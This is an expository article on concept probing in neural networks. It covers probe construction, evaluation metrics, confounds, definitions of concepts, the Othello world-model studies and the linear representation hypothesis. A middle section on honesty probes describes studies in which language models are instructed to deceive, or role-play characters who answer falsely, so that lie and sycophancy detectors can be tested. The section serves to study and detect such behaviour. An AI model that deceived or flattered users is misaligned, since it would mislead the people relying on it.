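# Concept Probing in Generative Models

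## What a concept probe is and what it tries to separate

A concept probe is a small, simple model that predicts a property of an example, such as sadness in a passage of text or depth in a picture, from the numbers a neural network computes while processing that example. To build one, a researcher records these numbers for examples with and without the property, then fits the probe to them. If the probe predicts well on examples not used to fit it, the network's internal numbers carry information about the property, at least in the sense that a simple formula can recover it.

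Much of the interest in the method comes from generative models, which are trained to produce data such as text, images, video or music that resembles their training data. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers design only the training process, through which the network learns its capabilities. Nobody gives these models a definition of sadness or depth, so if something inside a text generator corresponds to sadness, the generator learned it from text.

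### What a generative model computes

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another, using weights learned in training. The list a layer produces for one position in the input is called an activation. An activation with 4,096 entries is also a point in 4,096-dimensional space, which is why researchers talk about "directions" inside a model.

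A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts which token comes next. Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first looks up a starting vector for each token, called its embedding. Then it alternates between attention layers, which move information from one position to another, and feed-forward layers, which work on each position separately. Each layer adds its output to the vector at a position instead of overwriting it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Llama-3-8B, an openly available language model, has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 entries, so a sentence of fifty tokens produces 1,600 activations, any of which a probe could use.

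Many image generators are diffusion models, which train on pictures mixed with random noise and learn to remove the noise. To generate a picture, such a model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step (Pham, 2026, *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*). Each of its activations therefore belongs to a denoising step as well as to a layer and a position.

### Building a probe

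*What are They Thinking?* (Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole procedure for language models, with ambition as one of its four concepts. The researchers started with a written definition, then took sentences from old books as templates and had GPT-4o write two new sentences from each, one that shows ambition and one that does not. In one pair, Jake announces that he aims to reach a million followers this year, and Sarah posts that she needs the followers to see something. A separate prompted classifier, which had to agree with human labels more than 90% of the time, relabelled every sentence. The researchers kept only pairs whose two sentences received opposite labels, which left 11,854 examples.

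The pairing is meant to keep the two groups alike in everything except ambition. If the ambitious sentences were all longer, or all about business, a probe could separate the groups by length or topic instead. In practice, the concept is then whatever distinguishes the two groups, though researchers disagree about what else a concept should be.

The next step is to run every example through the model and save an activation at each layer. The researcher has to choose which token position to record, and this choice can affect what the probe detects. Abdelwahab and colleagues tried the last token, whose activation can draw on the whole sentence, and also the average over all tokens. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, a study of true and false statements, recorded the punctuation mark at the end of each statement. When they recorded the final word instead, the activations sometimes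 grouped by that word, with statements ending in "China" in one cluster whether true or false. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, recorded only the tokens of the reply, because their training pairs for deception differed only in an instruction that told the model to be honest or deceptive. If they had included the instruction, a probe could have separated the honest and deceptive examples just by detecting the word "deceptive".

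Abdelwahab and colleagues fitted their probes on 70% of the examples, used 10% for validation, and tested on the remaining 20%. A concept's decodability is how well a probe predicts it on examples the probe was not fitted to. Researchers fit a probe at every layer because they don't know in advance where in the network a concept will show up. For ambition in Llama-3-8B, probes on the last token were right 81% of the time at the first layer, 91% at layer 15 and 92% at layer 32, compared with 50% for guessing. In diffusion models, researchers also fit probes at different denoising steps. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) fitted 240 probes for each property they looked for in the image generator Stable Diffusion, one for every combination of 16 layers and 15 steps.

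Held-out examples made the same way as the training examples share their quirks, as Abdelwahab and colleagues acknowledge about their own test set. Bajwa and Poesio therefore give more weight to test sets made differently. They trained a probe for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) on statements about topics such as cities, companies and Spanish vocabulary, and tested it on arithmetic.

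### The score and two ways of fitting it

Most concept probes are linear. A linear probe multiplies each entry of the activation $h$ by a weight, adds up the results, and adds a constant:

$$s(h) = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_dh_d + b$$

If the score $s$ exceeds a threshold, the probe counts the concept as present. The weights $w_1,\dots,w_d$ form a vector with as many entries as the activation, so they define a direction in activation space, called the concept direction. Moving an activation along this direction raises the score, and moving it at right angles to this direction leaves the score unchanged.

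The simplest way to choose the weights is the mean difference. Average the activations of the examples with the concept, average those without it, and subtract:

$$w = \mu_1 - \mu_0$$

For example, a toy network whose activations have only two entries might give (3,1) and (5,3) for two sad sentences, and (1,1) and (1,−1) for two neutral ones. The averages are (4,2) and (1,0), so the mean difference is (3,2). With $b = 0$, the score is three times the first entry plus twice the second, which gives 11 and 21 for the sad sentences and 5 and 1 for the neutral ones. The sad sentences average 16 and the neutral ones 3, so a threshold halfway between them is 9.5. A new sentence with activation (4,−1) scores 12 − 2 = 10, just above the threshold, so the probe counts it as sad.

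Logistic regression, the other common method, gets its weights by search. It converts the score into a probability,

$$p(h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s(h)}}$$

and adjusts $w$ and $b$ to make the probabilities of the correct labels as high as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. It supplies its own threshold, since $p$ passes one half where $s$ is zero. When a straight boundary can separate the examples perfectly and the penalty is very weak, the method settles close to the boundary that leaves the widest gap to the nearest examples on each side. In the toy network that boundary runs where the first entry equals 2, and the second entry gets almost no weight.

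Both probes classify the four original sentences correctly and label (4,−1) sad, but they disagree about a sentence with activation (1,4). The mean-difference probe scores it 3 + 8 = 11 and labels it sad, while logistic regression uses only the first entry, which is 1, and labels it neutral. Which one is right depends on what the second entry represents. If it tracks sentence length, and the sad sentences just happened to be longer, the mean-difference probe's sadness direction partly reflects length. If it is part of how the network represents sadness, logistic regression has left that part out. We can't tell which is true from the four labelled sentences, or from more sentences of the same kind.

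Marks and Tegmark describe a case in which the mean difference works better than logistic regression. A network represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another, and the two directions are not at right angles. The unrelated feature therefore affects the truth score, and logistic regression tilts its direction to cancel that effect. The tilted direction classifies well but no longer points along truth. In the mean difference, the unrelated feature averages out if it is equally common among true and false statements, a condition that the toy network does not meet.

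In practice the two methods often agree. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares the directions they find by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. For compassion, the similarity was 0.99 in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model. For honesty in the Qwen model, where the two groups of activations overlapped more, it was 0.80.

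Accuracy, the share of examples a probe gets right, depends on the threshold, and a threshold that works well on one set of texts may work badly on another. Many studies therefore report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen example with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen example without it. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. If two sad test sentences score 10 and 14 and two neutral ones score 4 and 12, the sad sentence scores higher in three of the four possible sad-neutral pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, Bajwa and Poesio can use it to compare logistic regression with the mean difference, even though the two produce scores on different scales.

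### Where probes came from

Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) traces probing to two 2015 studies, by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, which predicted grammatical and semantic properties from fixed word vectors. The name comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), in which Alain and Bengio trained linear classifiers on successive layers of image-recognition networks without altering the networks. They compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% on the raw pixels to 31% at the last block.

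These probes predicted the same classes that the network had learned to predict. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, let the user choose the concept. To define "striped", a user collects a set of striped pictures and a set of random ones, then fits a linear classifier to separate the network's activations on the two sets. About thirty striped pictures from a search engine could be enough. The vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is the concept activation vector. Kim and colleagues used it to measure how much a small step toward "striped" raised a network's score for "zebra". They also noted that any set of pictures yields a vector, even a random set. They therefore refitted each vector, typically 500 times, against fresh random pictures and discarded concepts whose effect on the network's output was inconsistent.

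With a classifier, we at least know some of what it had to learn. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (Konz, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023) probed image classifiers for snakes, which were among the training classes, and for abrupt changes from fine detail to smooth surface, which were not. Probes for snakes improved all the way to the last layers, while probes for the change in detail did best in the middle layers and worse afterwards, plausibly because later layers had turned that information into something closer to the class labels.

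Models trained only to predict the next token or to remove noise come with no specification of the concepts they represent. Training keeps whatever helps prediction. A representation of sadness would help a language model predict what a grieving character will say next, but so would a record of which words tend to appear near "funeral". The training objective has no term that favors one over the other, so researchers need experiments to establish what a successful probe has found.

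### What a good score leaves open

A probe can score well on held-out examples without having found a concept that the model uses, for at least three reasons. It may have detected something that only correlates with the concept in the data. Its score may come from its own training rather than from how the model represents the concept. Or it may have found information that is present in the model but never used.

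A nuisance attribute is a property that differs from the target concept but may occur together with it in the data. For truth, an obvious candidate is how probable a text is. Marks and Tegmark measured this for simple statements that place a city in a country, and found a correlation of 0.85 between the truth of a statement and the log probability that the language model LLaMA-2-70B assigned to it. A probe that detected only probable text would therefore have seemed to detect truth fairly well. When they inserted "not" into the statements, the correlation changed to −0.63, because after "The city of Paris is not in" the model assigns "France" the highest probability of any country. Earlier truth probes had failed on statements containing "not", as one would expect if they had detected a nuisance attribute instead of truth.

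Vocabulary is a harder confound to remove. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, reran several published probing analyses with fixed word vectors in place of a language model's activations. Each word had one vector regardless of context, and each story was represented by the average of its word vectors. On stories written to convey one of twelve emotions without naming it, this method reached an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88. Language models still did better on several of Barenholtz's tests, so the result is a baseline and does not show that they represent nothing more than vocabulary. But it makes a score in the high eighties much weaker evidence that they do represent more. The ambition probes gave a similar result with a language model's own embeddings. Averaging Llama-3-8B's raw token embeddings, before any layer had processed them, allowed 87% accuracy despite the careful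 pairing.

The probe itself can also memorise labels, because it has thousands of trained weights. A linear probe on a 4,096-entry activation can fit almost any labelling of up to 4,097 examples, even a random one. Testing on held-out examples exposes most of this memorisation, but not when the same words appear in the training and test examples, because a memorised link between a word and a label then carries over. Control tasks, which assign random labels to words, measure how much of a score could come from this kind of memorisation.

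Probes can also be tested on an untrained network for comparison. Alain and Bengio probed a network for handwritten digits before training, and its random layers alone cut the probes' error from 8% to 2%. Chen and colleagues made the same comparison for Stable Diffusion, using probes to mark the main object in a picture and scoring the overlap with a reference outline from 0 to 1. Probes on the trained network scored 0.85, while the best on a network with random weights scored 0.30. The probes had the same form in both cases, so the gap is hard to attribute to them.

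Abdelwahab and colleagues ran two checks of their own. In the first, they shuffled the training labels, and accuracy on the true labels dropped to about 50%. This would have happened whatever the activations contained, since shuffled labels carry no information about ambition. The second check is more informative because it used a probe with only 40 weights, which has little room to memorise thousands of sentences. They reduced the activations to 40 numbers, and the probe was still right at least 75% of the time at each of the three layers they tried in Llama-3-8B.

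A probe can find the right concept in the network without showing whether the model uses it. According to Elhage and colleagues, information that a layer adds to the residual stream stays there until another layer removes it, so a probe at layer 20 can recover information that no later layer uses. Belinkov describes an experiment in which Ravichander and colleagues built training sets where a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it could not help a model with its task. Probes could still recover the property from the trained models.

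For this reason, Sharkey and colleagues advise treating a probe's result as a hypothesis about what a model uses, and testing it by intervening on the activations. Steering is one such intervention. It adds a direction to the activations while the model runs, to see whether the output changes. The direction that best predicts a concept may not be the best one for steering it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared the two for truthfulness and sentiment in three language models, and the best directions differed in all six cases. Steering worked better with directions closer to the mean difference, which is the difference between the average activations of examples with and without the concept. The best probes used directions further from it, because they also corrected for how widely the activations spread within each group.

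## What researchers mean by a concept

Researchers name a probe after a concept, such as ambition or truth, but they do not share a definition of "concept". *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025) surveyed methods that explain neural networks through concepts and found that researchers define the term "in very different ways". In a bird classifier, a concept could be an attribute that people have already named, such as a beak. It could also be a group of images that the network treats as similar, a fragment of one training image, or a phrase from a written description of a species. The definition a study uses determines what its probe would have to find.

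### Definitions in use

Many papers on image models treat a concept as a high-level feature that people can interpret. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) attributes to Poeta and colleagues a definition of concepts as "human-interpretable high-level features" of the input that play an important part in the model's decisions. The requirement of importance is awkward for probing. Sadness is clearly high-level and interpretable, but under this definition a researcher would have to show that a model uses it before calling it a concept.

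In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) wrote that defining a concept precisely "is not easy" and listed three desirable properties instead. Examples of a concept should be meaningful, so that different people interpret them similarly. They should also be coherent, which means that they resemble one another and differ from examples of other concepts. Finally, the concept should be important, which means that the model needs it to predict a class correctly. When thirty people described groups of image fragments in one word, an average of 56% chose the most common word or a synonym, so people agreed only partly even about visible things. Importance did not always match intuition. For one image classifier, the most important concept in basketball pictures was the players' jerseys, not the ball, and 48 of the 50 training pictures that the researchers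 inspected contained a jersey.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as "a distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" that is recognisable in different contexts, and drops the requirement that people can interpret it. The word "bank" can mean a lender or a riverside depending on the sentence, but the concept of a lender stays the same across sentences. Barez, Wu and colleagues use a separate term, feature, for a structure in activation space that both predicts a concept and affects the model's behaviour. This distinction suits probing better because a researcher can first test whether a model represents sadness and then whether it uses that representation.

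In knowledge representation, the branch of AI that encodes facts as logical statements, a concept is a predicate, something that is true or false of an object, and is characterised by its relations to other predicates. For example, if heads are parts of people, then a picture of a head should also count as containing a person. Lee and colleagues point out that the choice of relations affects which inferences are easy. Classifying dogs and cats as pets makes it easier to predict that they will appear with humans than classifying them by zoological family. By this standard, a sadness probe has to separate sad texts from neutral ones, and its results should also be consistent with those of probes for related concepts. If the grief probe gives a positive result for a text, that text should not be classified as cheerful.

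*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) makes the link between words and things formal. A concept there pairs a set of objects $M$ with a set of sentences $T$, such that

$$T = \gamma(M), \qquad M = \beta(T)$$

In formal concept analysis, the theory behind this definition, $\gamma$ collects every sentence that is true of all the objects in $M$, and $\beta$ collects every object for which all the sentences in $T$ are true. In a collection of a red ball, a red car and a blue car, "is red" is true of the ball and the red car, while "is a car" is true of the two cars, so they belong to different concepts. Without the red car, "is red" and "is a ball" would both be true of only the ball, so they would belong to the same concept. Likewise, "is sad" and "is long" belong to the same concept in a probing dataset if the sad sentences are exactly the long ones.

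A concept can also be a hidden variable, meaning a fact about how the data were produced that is not recorded in the data. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give the example of a product reviewer's mood. A miserable person can be paid to write a cheerful review. In that case, a probe for the writer's mood should detect sadness, but a probe for the text's tone should not.

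Learning theory, the mathematical study of what a learner can infer from examples, has the most permissive definition. Since Leslie Valiant's 1984 paper *A Theory of the Learnable*, the field has treated a concept as a function that answers yes or no for every possible input:

$$c: X \to \{0,1\}$$

Under this definition, the function doesn't have to matter to people or to any model, so "contains an even number of commas" is as much a concept as sadness. This definition comes closest to what a researcher gives a probe, which is a set of inputs, each labeled yes or no.

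### Borderline examples

A story might describe a man who smiles through his father's funeral and then asks who will get the car. Psychologists have proposed three main theories of how people sort things into categories, and each suggests a different way to decide whether the story counts as sad.

In the classical theory, a concept is a list of conditions that are individually necessary and jointly sufficient. For example, a bachelor is an unmarried man. Under this theory, the story has a correct label, and if two people disagree about it, either one of them has made a mistake or the definition needs tightening.

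According to prototype theory, which grew out of Eleanor Rosch's experiments in the 1970s, people categorize a thing by comparing it with a typical member of the category. A robin, for example, is a better example of a bird than a penguin. On this view, sadness would come in degrees, so labellers should give the funeral story a middling score or leave it out.

According to exemplar theory, which Medin and Schaffer set out in 1978, people classify a new case by comparing it with individual cases they remember, rather than with a typical member of the category. Two labellers who remember different sad stories can therefore disagree about whether a new story is sad without either being wrong. A dataset should keep both answers, because a majority vote would hide a real difference.

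The two kinds of comparison can give different results for the same activation. A mean-difference probe with its threshold halfway between the groups assigns an activation to the group with the nearer average, which makes it a prototype rule. In the toy network described earlier, the sad sentences average (4,2) and the neutral ones (1,0). An activation of (1,4) is 3.6 units from the sad average and 4.0 from the neutral one, so the probe labels it sad. But the nearest example is the neutral sentence at (1,1), 3.0 units away, so a rule that goes by the nearest remembered case would label the activation neutral.

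Abdelwahab and colleagues, who built the ambition probes, define a concept as an entity with a set of features that determine membership, and they cite prototype theory for this definition. Their procedure looks more classical, since their labels don't allow degrees of membership.

### Abstract concepts

*Does Deep Learning Learn to Abstract?* (An, Lin and colleagues, 2023) opens with the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou's distinction between concrete concepts, which concern things in the world, and abstract concepts, which concern internal events. "Striped" is concrete, and a small set of pictures can convey it because the stripes are visible in every one. A sentence can convey an abstract concept such as envy without containing any particular word, object or action, so the reader infers the envy from how the parts of the sentence fit together.

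This makes envy hard to define by examples. Envious people in stories tend to have rivals and to compare houses, salaries or looks, so a collection of such stories could equally be about rivalry. Removing the rivals helps, but if a researcher removes everything that usually accompanies envy, readers have little left to recognise it by. Abdelwahab and colleagues, who also built an envy dataset, had their text generator change the setting every five examples, using settings such as workplaces, sports, politics and music. They checked their automatic labels against 360 to 600 sentences per concept that students had labelled by hand. They acknowledge that some of the sentences were quite subjective and that they do not know how much error this introduced.

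In this literature, "abstract" can also mean a general pattern that a model can reuse with new content. An and colleagues tested two language models, T5 and GPT-2, on translating sentences from one artificial language into another. They first trained some copies of each model on a task with the same grammar but different words. This raised T5's share of exactly correct translations from 18.7% to 71.9%, and GPT-2's from 8.0% to 47.9%. When the first task used a different target grammar, the scores were 16.0% and 8.1%, about the same as without the extra training. Since the words differed, the models probably carried over the grammar. This is evidence about what a model can learn to do, obtained without reading its activations.

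The term "abstract concepts" may refer to rules for rearranging symbols, such as grammar, or to internal events, such as envy. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) treats abstraction as a scale, from words that start with "anti-", through grammatical roles such as direct objects, up to categories such as legal terminology. A probe's success at the low end of this scale is little evidence that one will work at the high end.

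### Three targets called honesty

Researchers have used "honesty" to mean different things. They have labelled examples by whether a statement is true, whether the speaker means to deceive, or whether the prompt asked for honesty.

Someone who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia and says so makes a false statement without trying to deceive anyone. If the same person answers "Canberra" to mislead a rival, the statement is true but the intent is deceptive. In both cases, a label for truth and a label for honesty would disagree.

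Prompt-based labels depend on neither. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes training pairs in which the same sentence about the blue whale follows an instruction to act as either an honest or a deceptive person. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes the label in such datasets as "the instruction was deceptive". In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, changing the subject matter and structure of the factual sentences accounted for only 2.5% of the variation in the probes' performance, which the paper takes as evidence that the probes detect intent. But changing those sentences would also have little effect on a probe that detected only the instruction.

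von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, rebuilt probes of all three kinds and compared them on the same test. They asked language models yes-or-no questions such as whether the Earth is round. Each model answered once as a helpful assistant, correctly, and once in the role of someone like a flat-earther, incorrectly. In the first version of the test, each answer kept its own prompt, so a probe could succeed just by recognising the role. In the second version, the researchers placed both answers after the role-play prompt. The table gives AUROC for the model Llama 3.3 70B.

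| How the probe's training examples were labelled | Each answer with its own prompt | Both answers after the role-play prompt |
|---|---|---|
| True or false statement | 0.899 | 0.885 |
| Character with a motive to be honest or to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 |
| Instruction to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 |
| Instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 |

The probe trained on true and false statements hardly changed, while one of the instruction-based probes fell below chance. The labels cannot fully explain this difference, because the two instruction-based probes used nearly identical data and differed mainly in how the researchers fitted them.

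Whether a low score means a probe has failed depends on what the probe is meant to detect. Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. By this definition, a model playing a flat-earther lies when it says the Earth is flat, although the character believes it. A probe for a speaker's intent to deceive should not flag that answer, so it could score poorly under this definition while working as intended.

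### The dataset as the definition

Most probing studies avoid the dispute by letting the labelled dataset define the concept, as the ambition study did. Other researchers can then inspect and challenge the examples, and fit the same concept on any model. Abdelwahab and colleagues also value being able to choose the concept beforehand, which is not possible with methods that discover concepts without labels.

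The cost is that a finite set of examples never singles out one concept. If there are $N$ possible inputs and a researcher labels $n$ of them, the number of yes-or-no functions that agree with every label is

$$2^{N-n}$$

If six of ten possible inputs are labelled, sixteen concepts fit the labels perfectly. For English sentences, the number is vastly larger. A linear probe can represent only some of these concepts, and the fitting method selects one, which may not be the one the researcher had in mind. Truth is a well-studied example. *The Truth Was Never Gone* recounts a 2024 finding that a direction learned only from affirmative statements mixes truth with something that depends on whether the statement contains a negation. Adding negated statements to the dataset separates the two.

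A dataset also reflects the habits of whoever made it. Abdelwahab and colleagues read several of their sentence pairs to check that both sentences kept the template's structure, but did not verify this systematically, so their concept of "ambition" may include some differences in structure. Such habits also make results from different datasets hard to compare. If two honesty probes give different results for the same model, their datasets may define honesty differently.

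### The Othello board

The labels can also be accurate but use different categories from the model's. The best-known case comes from Othello, a game in which black and white take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Every move must trap at least one line of opposing discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can flip several times, so the player who first played on a square may not hold it now.

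In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer to continue lists of Othello moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square except the four that are full at the start. The researchers never showed it a board or told it the rules. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the model's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. It had not simply memorised games. Othello has four possible opening moves, and when the researchers retrained the model without any games that began with one particular opening, it still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time on games it had never seen.

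They then fitted probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error of 20.4% at the best layer, not much better than the 26.7% on an untrained network. Small nonlinear networks reduced the error to 1.7%, but their error on the untrained network stayed above 25%. The researchers concluded that the model had a representation of the board and that it was nonlinear "in an essential way".

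They also checked whether the model used this information. They adjusted the activations until the nonlinear probe classified one disc as the other colour, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors, counting both illegal moves and missed legal ones, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same model with different labels in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They labelled each disc "mine" or "yours" from the current player's point of view, instead of black or white. Black discs are "mine" at odd-numbered moves and "yours" at even-numbered ones. With these labels, a linear probe could read the board with 99.6% accuracy. With black and white labels, they measured 75.0% accuracy for linear probes and 98.7% for nonlinear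 ones.

A little algebra explains the gap. Let $m$ be +1 for a disc that is "mine" and −1 for one that is "yours", and let $t$ be +1 at odd moves and −1 at even moves. A disc is black when $m$ and $t$ have the same sign, so its colour is the product $mt$. Suppose that the activations contain $m$ and $t$ along separate directions, but not their product. A linear probe can then compute only scores of the form

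$$s = am + bt + k$$

The two ways for a disc to be black give scores of $a+b+k$ and $-a-b+k$, and the two ways for it to be white give $a-b+k$ and $-a+b+k$. Both pairs average to $k$, so no threshold can separate the black scores from the white ones. A nonlinear probe can recover the colour by multiplying $m$ by $t$, but because the probe itself does the multiplication, its success does not show that the model represents colour anywhere.

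When Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations, the model's predictions changed to suit the altered board, with an average of 0.10 errors compared with 2.72 without the change. This worked as well as the earlier nonlinear method and needed only vector addition. They also found attention heads that attended only to every other move, as one would expect if the model tracks "mine" and "yours" rather than colours. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports the same player-relative representation, even in a model with a single layer.

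The model probably doesn't rely only on its internal board to find legal moves. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the research as showing that the model first updates its board and then uses it to find legal moves. But Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game onwards, the correct moves often appear at an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that the model may have shortcuts when few squares are empty.

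The original probe results were accurate for black and white, but it was a mistake to treat them as showing how the model represents the board. Nanda and colleagues describe the danger as "projecting our preconceptions", and admit that "mine" and "yours" make sense in hindsight, since the rules are the same for both players. In their thought experiment, a model of physics might represent squared distance linearly, because Newton's law of gravity uses the square of the distance between two objects. A researcher looking for distance would call this representation nonlinear, although squared distance might be the more natural quantity for the model's task.

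When a linear probe fails to find sadness, the model may not represent sadness, or it may divide emotions differently from the people who wrote the labels. Researchers have only a few plausible alternative ways to label an Othello board, but there are many more ways to divide human emotions, and some of the model's categories may have no name.

### When a network has a world model

The Othello studies describe the board inside the network as a "world model", a phrase that researchers use as loosely as "concept". In 2025 Kenneth Li, who led the first Othello study, proposed a stricter definition with Viégas and Wattenberg. It starts by separating the world from the data. A function $\alpha$ turns a state of the world $w$ into an input, as when a person has an experience and writes a review. The first part of the network, $f_1$, turns that input into activations. The network contains a world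 model if a simple function $g$ of those activations gives the same result as a simple description $\varphi$ of the world itself:

$$\varphi(w) = g(f_1(\alpha(w)))$$

Here $g$ is a probe, and $\varphi$ is what the labels are supposed to record. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a 2017 network that predicted the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked sentiment as well as the best classifiers of the time. The world includes the reviewer's feelings, the data consist of the text, $g$ reads that neuron, and $\varphi$ is a human judgement of sentiment. A labeller who sees only the review cannot tell real enthusiasm from praise that a miserable person was paid to write, so labels of this kind describe the text and only indirectly the writer.

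The equation alone is too easy to satisfy, so the definition adds further conditions. A world model counts as learned only if no equally simple function could read it directly from the input. Otherwise, the probe may have found a fact about the data that the network merely passed on. Tables of how often words occur together already contain rough linear patterns for gender and for countries and their capitals, so finding geography in a language model with a linear probe does not by itself show that the network worked it out. Similarly, for a system with $n$ variables, $2n+1$ successive readings of a single quantity are usually enough to reconstruct the state of the whole system without a neural network.

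Othello illustrates the condition. Whether a square is occupied depends only on whether its token has appeared in the list of moves, which a linear function of the input can compute. A probe that finds occupied squares has therefore not found anything learned in this sense. Working out who owns a disc requires tracking the flips, which a linear function of the moves cannot do in general.

A world model is emergent if no simple function could extract it from the network's output. This excludes concepts that the task itself requires, such as sentiment in a sentiment classifier. A world model is causal if it affects what the network does. In the review network, fixing the sentiment neuron at one value produced positive text, and fixing it at another produced negative text.

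A network can meet the definition of a world model without simulating the consequences of actions, but performing well is not enough. A program could play noughts and crosses perfectly from a lookup table without representing the board. A world model also doesn't have to cover everything the network does. Li and colleagues expect general-purpose systems to have at most local world models, which hold for some kinds of input and not others. For example, a representation of sadness in product reviews might be a world model even if it is no use for reading a novel.

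## What theory says a probe can prove

Most concept probes are linear, meaning they compute a weighted sum of an activation's entries, so they can find a concept only if such a sum can recover it. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that neural networks represent concepts as directions in activation space, which such a sum can recover. If it held for every concept, researchers would have a good reason to use linear probes, and a probe's failure to find a concept would be evidence that the model does not represent it.

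### The linear representation hypothesis

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguish three versions of the hypothesis. In the first, the vectors for words that differ only in one concept, such as "king" and "queen", always differ in the same direction. In the second, a linear probe can measure the concept. In the third, adding a vector to the activations changes the concept in the output without changing others.

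Their mathematics covers the last step of a language model, which turns a context $x$ into probabilities for the next word $y$. The model has a vector $\lambda(x)$ for the context and a vector $\gamma(y)$ for each word, and

$$P(y \mid x) \propto \exp\big(\lambda(x)^\top\gamma(y)\big)$$

Park and colleagues define a concept by pairs of words that differ in nothing else. For gender, the pairs include "king" and "queen", and "man" and "woman". The concept has a linear representation if there is a single direction $\bar\gamma$ such that $\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king}) = \alpha\bar\gamma$ for some positive number $\alpha$, and likewise for every other pair, each with its own $\alpha$. Taking the ratio of the two words' probabilities then gives

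$$\log\frac{P(\text{queen} \mid x)}{P(\text{king} \mid x)} = \lambda(x)^\top\big(\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})\big) = \alpha\,\lambda(x)^\top\bar\gamma$$

The right-hand side is the score of a linear probe with weights $\alpha\bar\gamma$. If the score is 2 and the next word is either "king" or "queen", the probability of "queen" is $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or 88%. The first version of the hypothesis therefore implies the second, at least at this layer. Another theorem covers steering. Under similar assumptions, adding a certain direction to the model's representation of the context raises the odds of "queen" against "king" without changing the odds of "king" against its French equivalent, "roi".

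A probe fitted to labelled examples may find a different direction from $\bar\gamma$. For example, if French texts were mostly about men, a gender probe could improve its score by detecting French. $\bar\gamma$ would not include a component for French, because it comes from pairs of words in the same language. Park and colleagues therefore suggest viewing $\bar\gamma$ as an "ideal" probe.

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) argues from theory that such directions form because next-token prediction and gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps, together favour linear representations. But Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, point out that such proofs apply only to the last layer. Experiments usually find the clearest linear representations in the middle layers, and nobody has a settled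 explanation for that. So for most of the layers researchers probe, the only evidence for the hypothesis is experimental.

Training on predictions alone cannot determine the angle between two concept directions. Park and colleagues show that the word vectors can be stretched or sheared without changing any prediction, as long as the context vectors change to compensate. Suppose two concepts have the directions (1,1) and (1,−1), which are at right angles. Stretching the first coordinate tenfold gives (10,1) and (10,−1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but the predictions stay the same.

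Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, add that rescaling activations changes a probe's weights and a difference between activations in opposite ways. If the first entry of every activation becomes ten times larger, a mean difference of (3,2) becomes (30,2), but a probe with weights (3,2) needs weights (0.3,2) to give the same scores. A mean-difference probe therefore depends on the scale of each entry, even though that scale may be unrelated to the concept.

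### Concepts that occupy several dimensions

The strong form of the hypothesis, that networks represent all their concepts as single directions, is false. Lee, Canby and colleagues list several counterexamples, including the days of the week, which the language models GPT-2-small and Mistral 7B arrange in a circle. An idealised version puts day $k$ at the point

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi k}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi k}{7}\right)$$

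with Monday as day 0. A straight line can separate any run of consecutive days from the rest, so a linear probe could detect Mondays or weekends. It could not detect "Monday, Wednesday or Friday" if the activations contained nothing else about the day, because no straight line separates those three points from the other four. A single direction also confuses some days with each other. Along the direction that points to Monday, Tuesday and Sunday both have the value 0.62.

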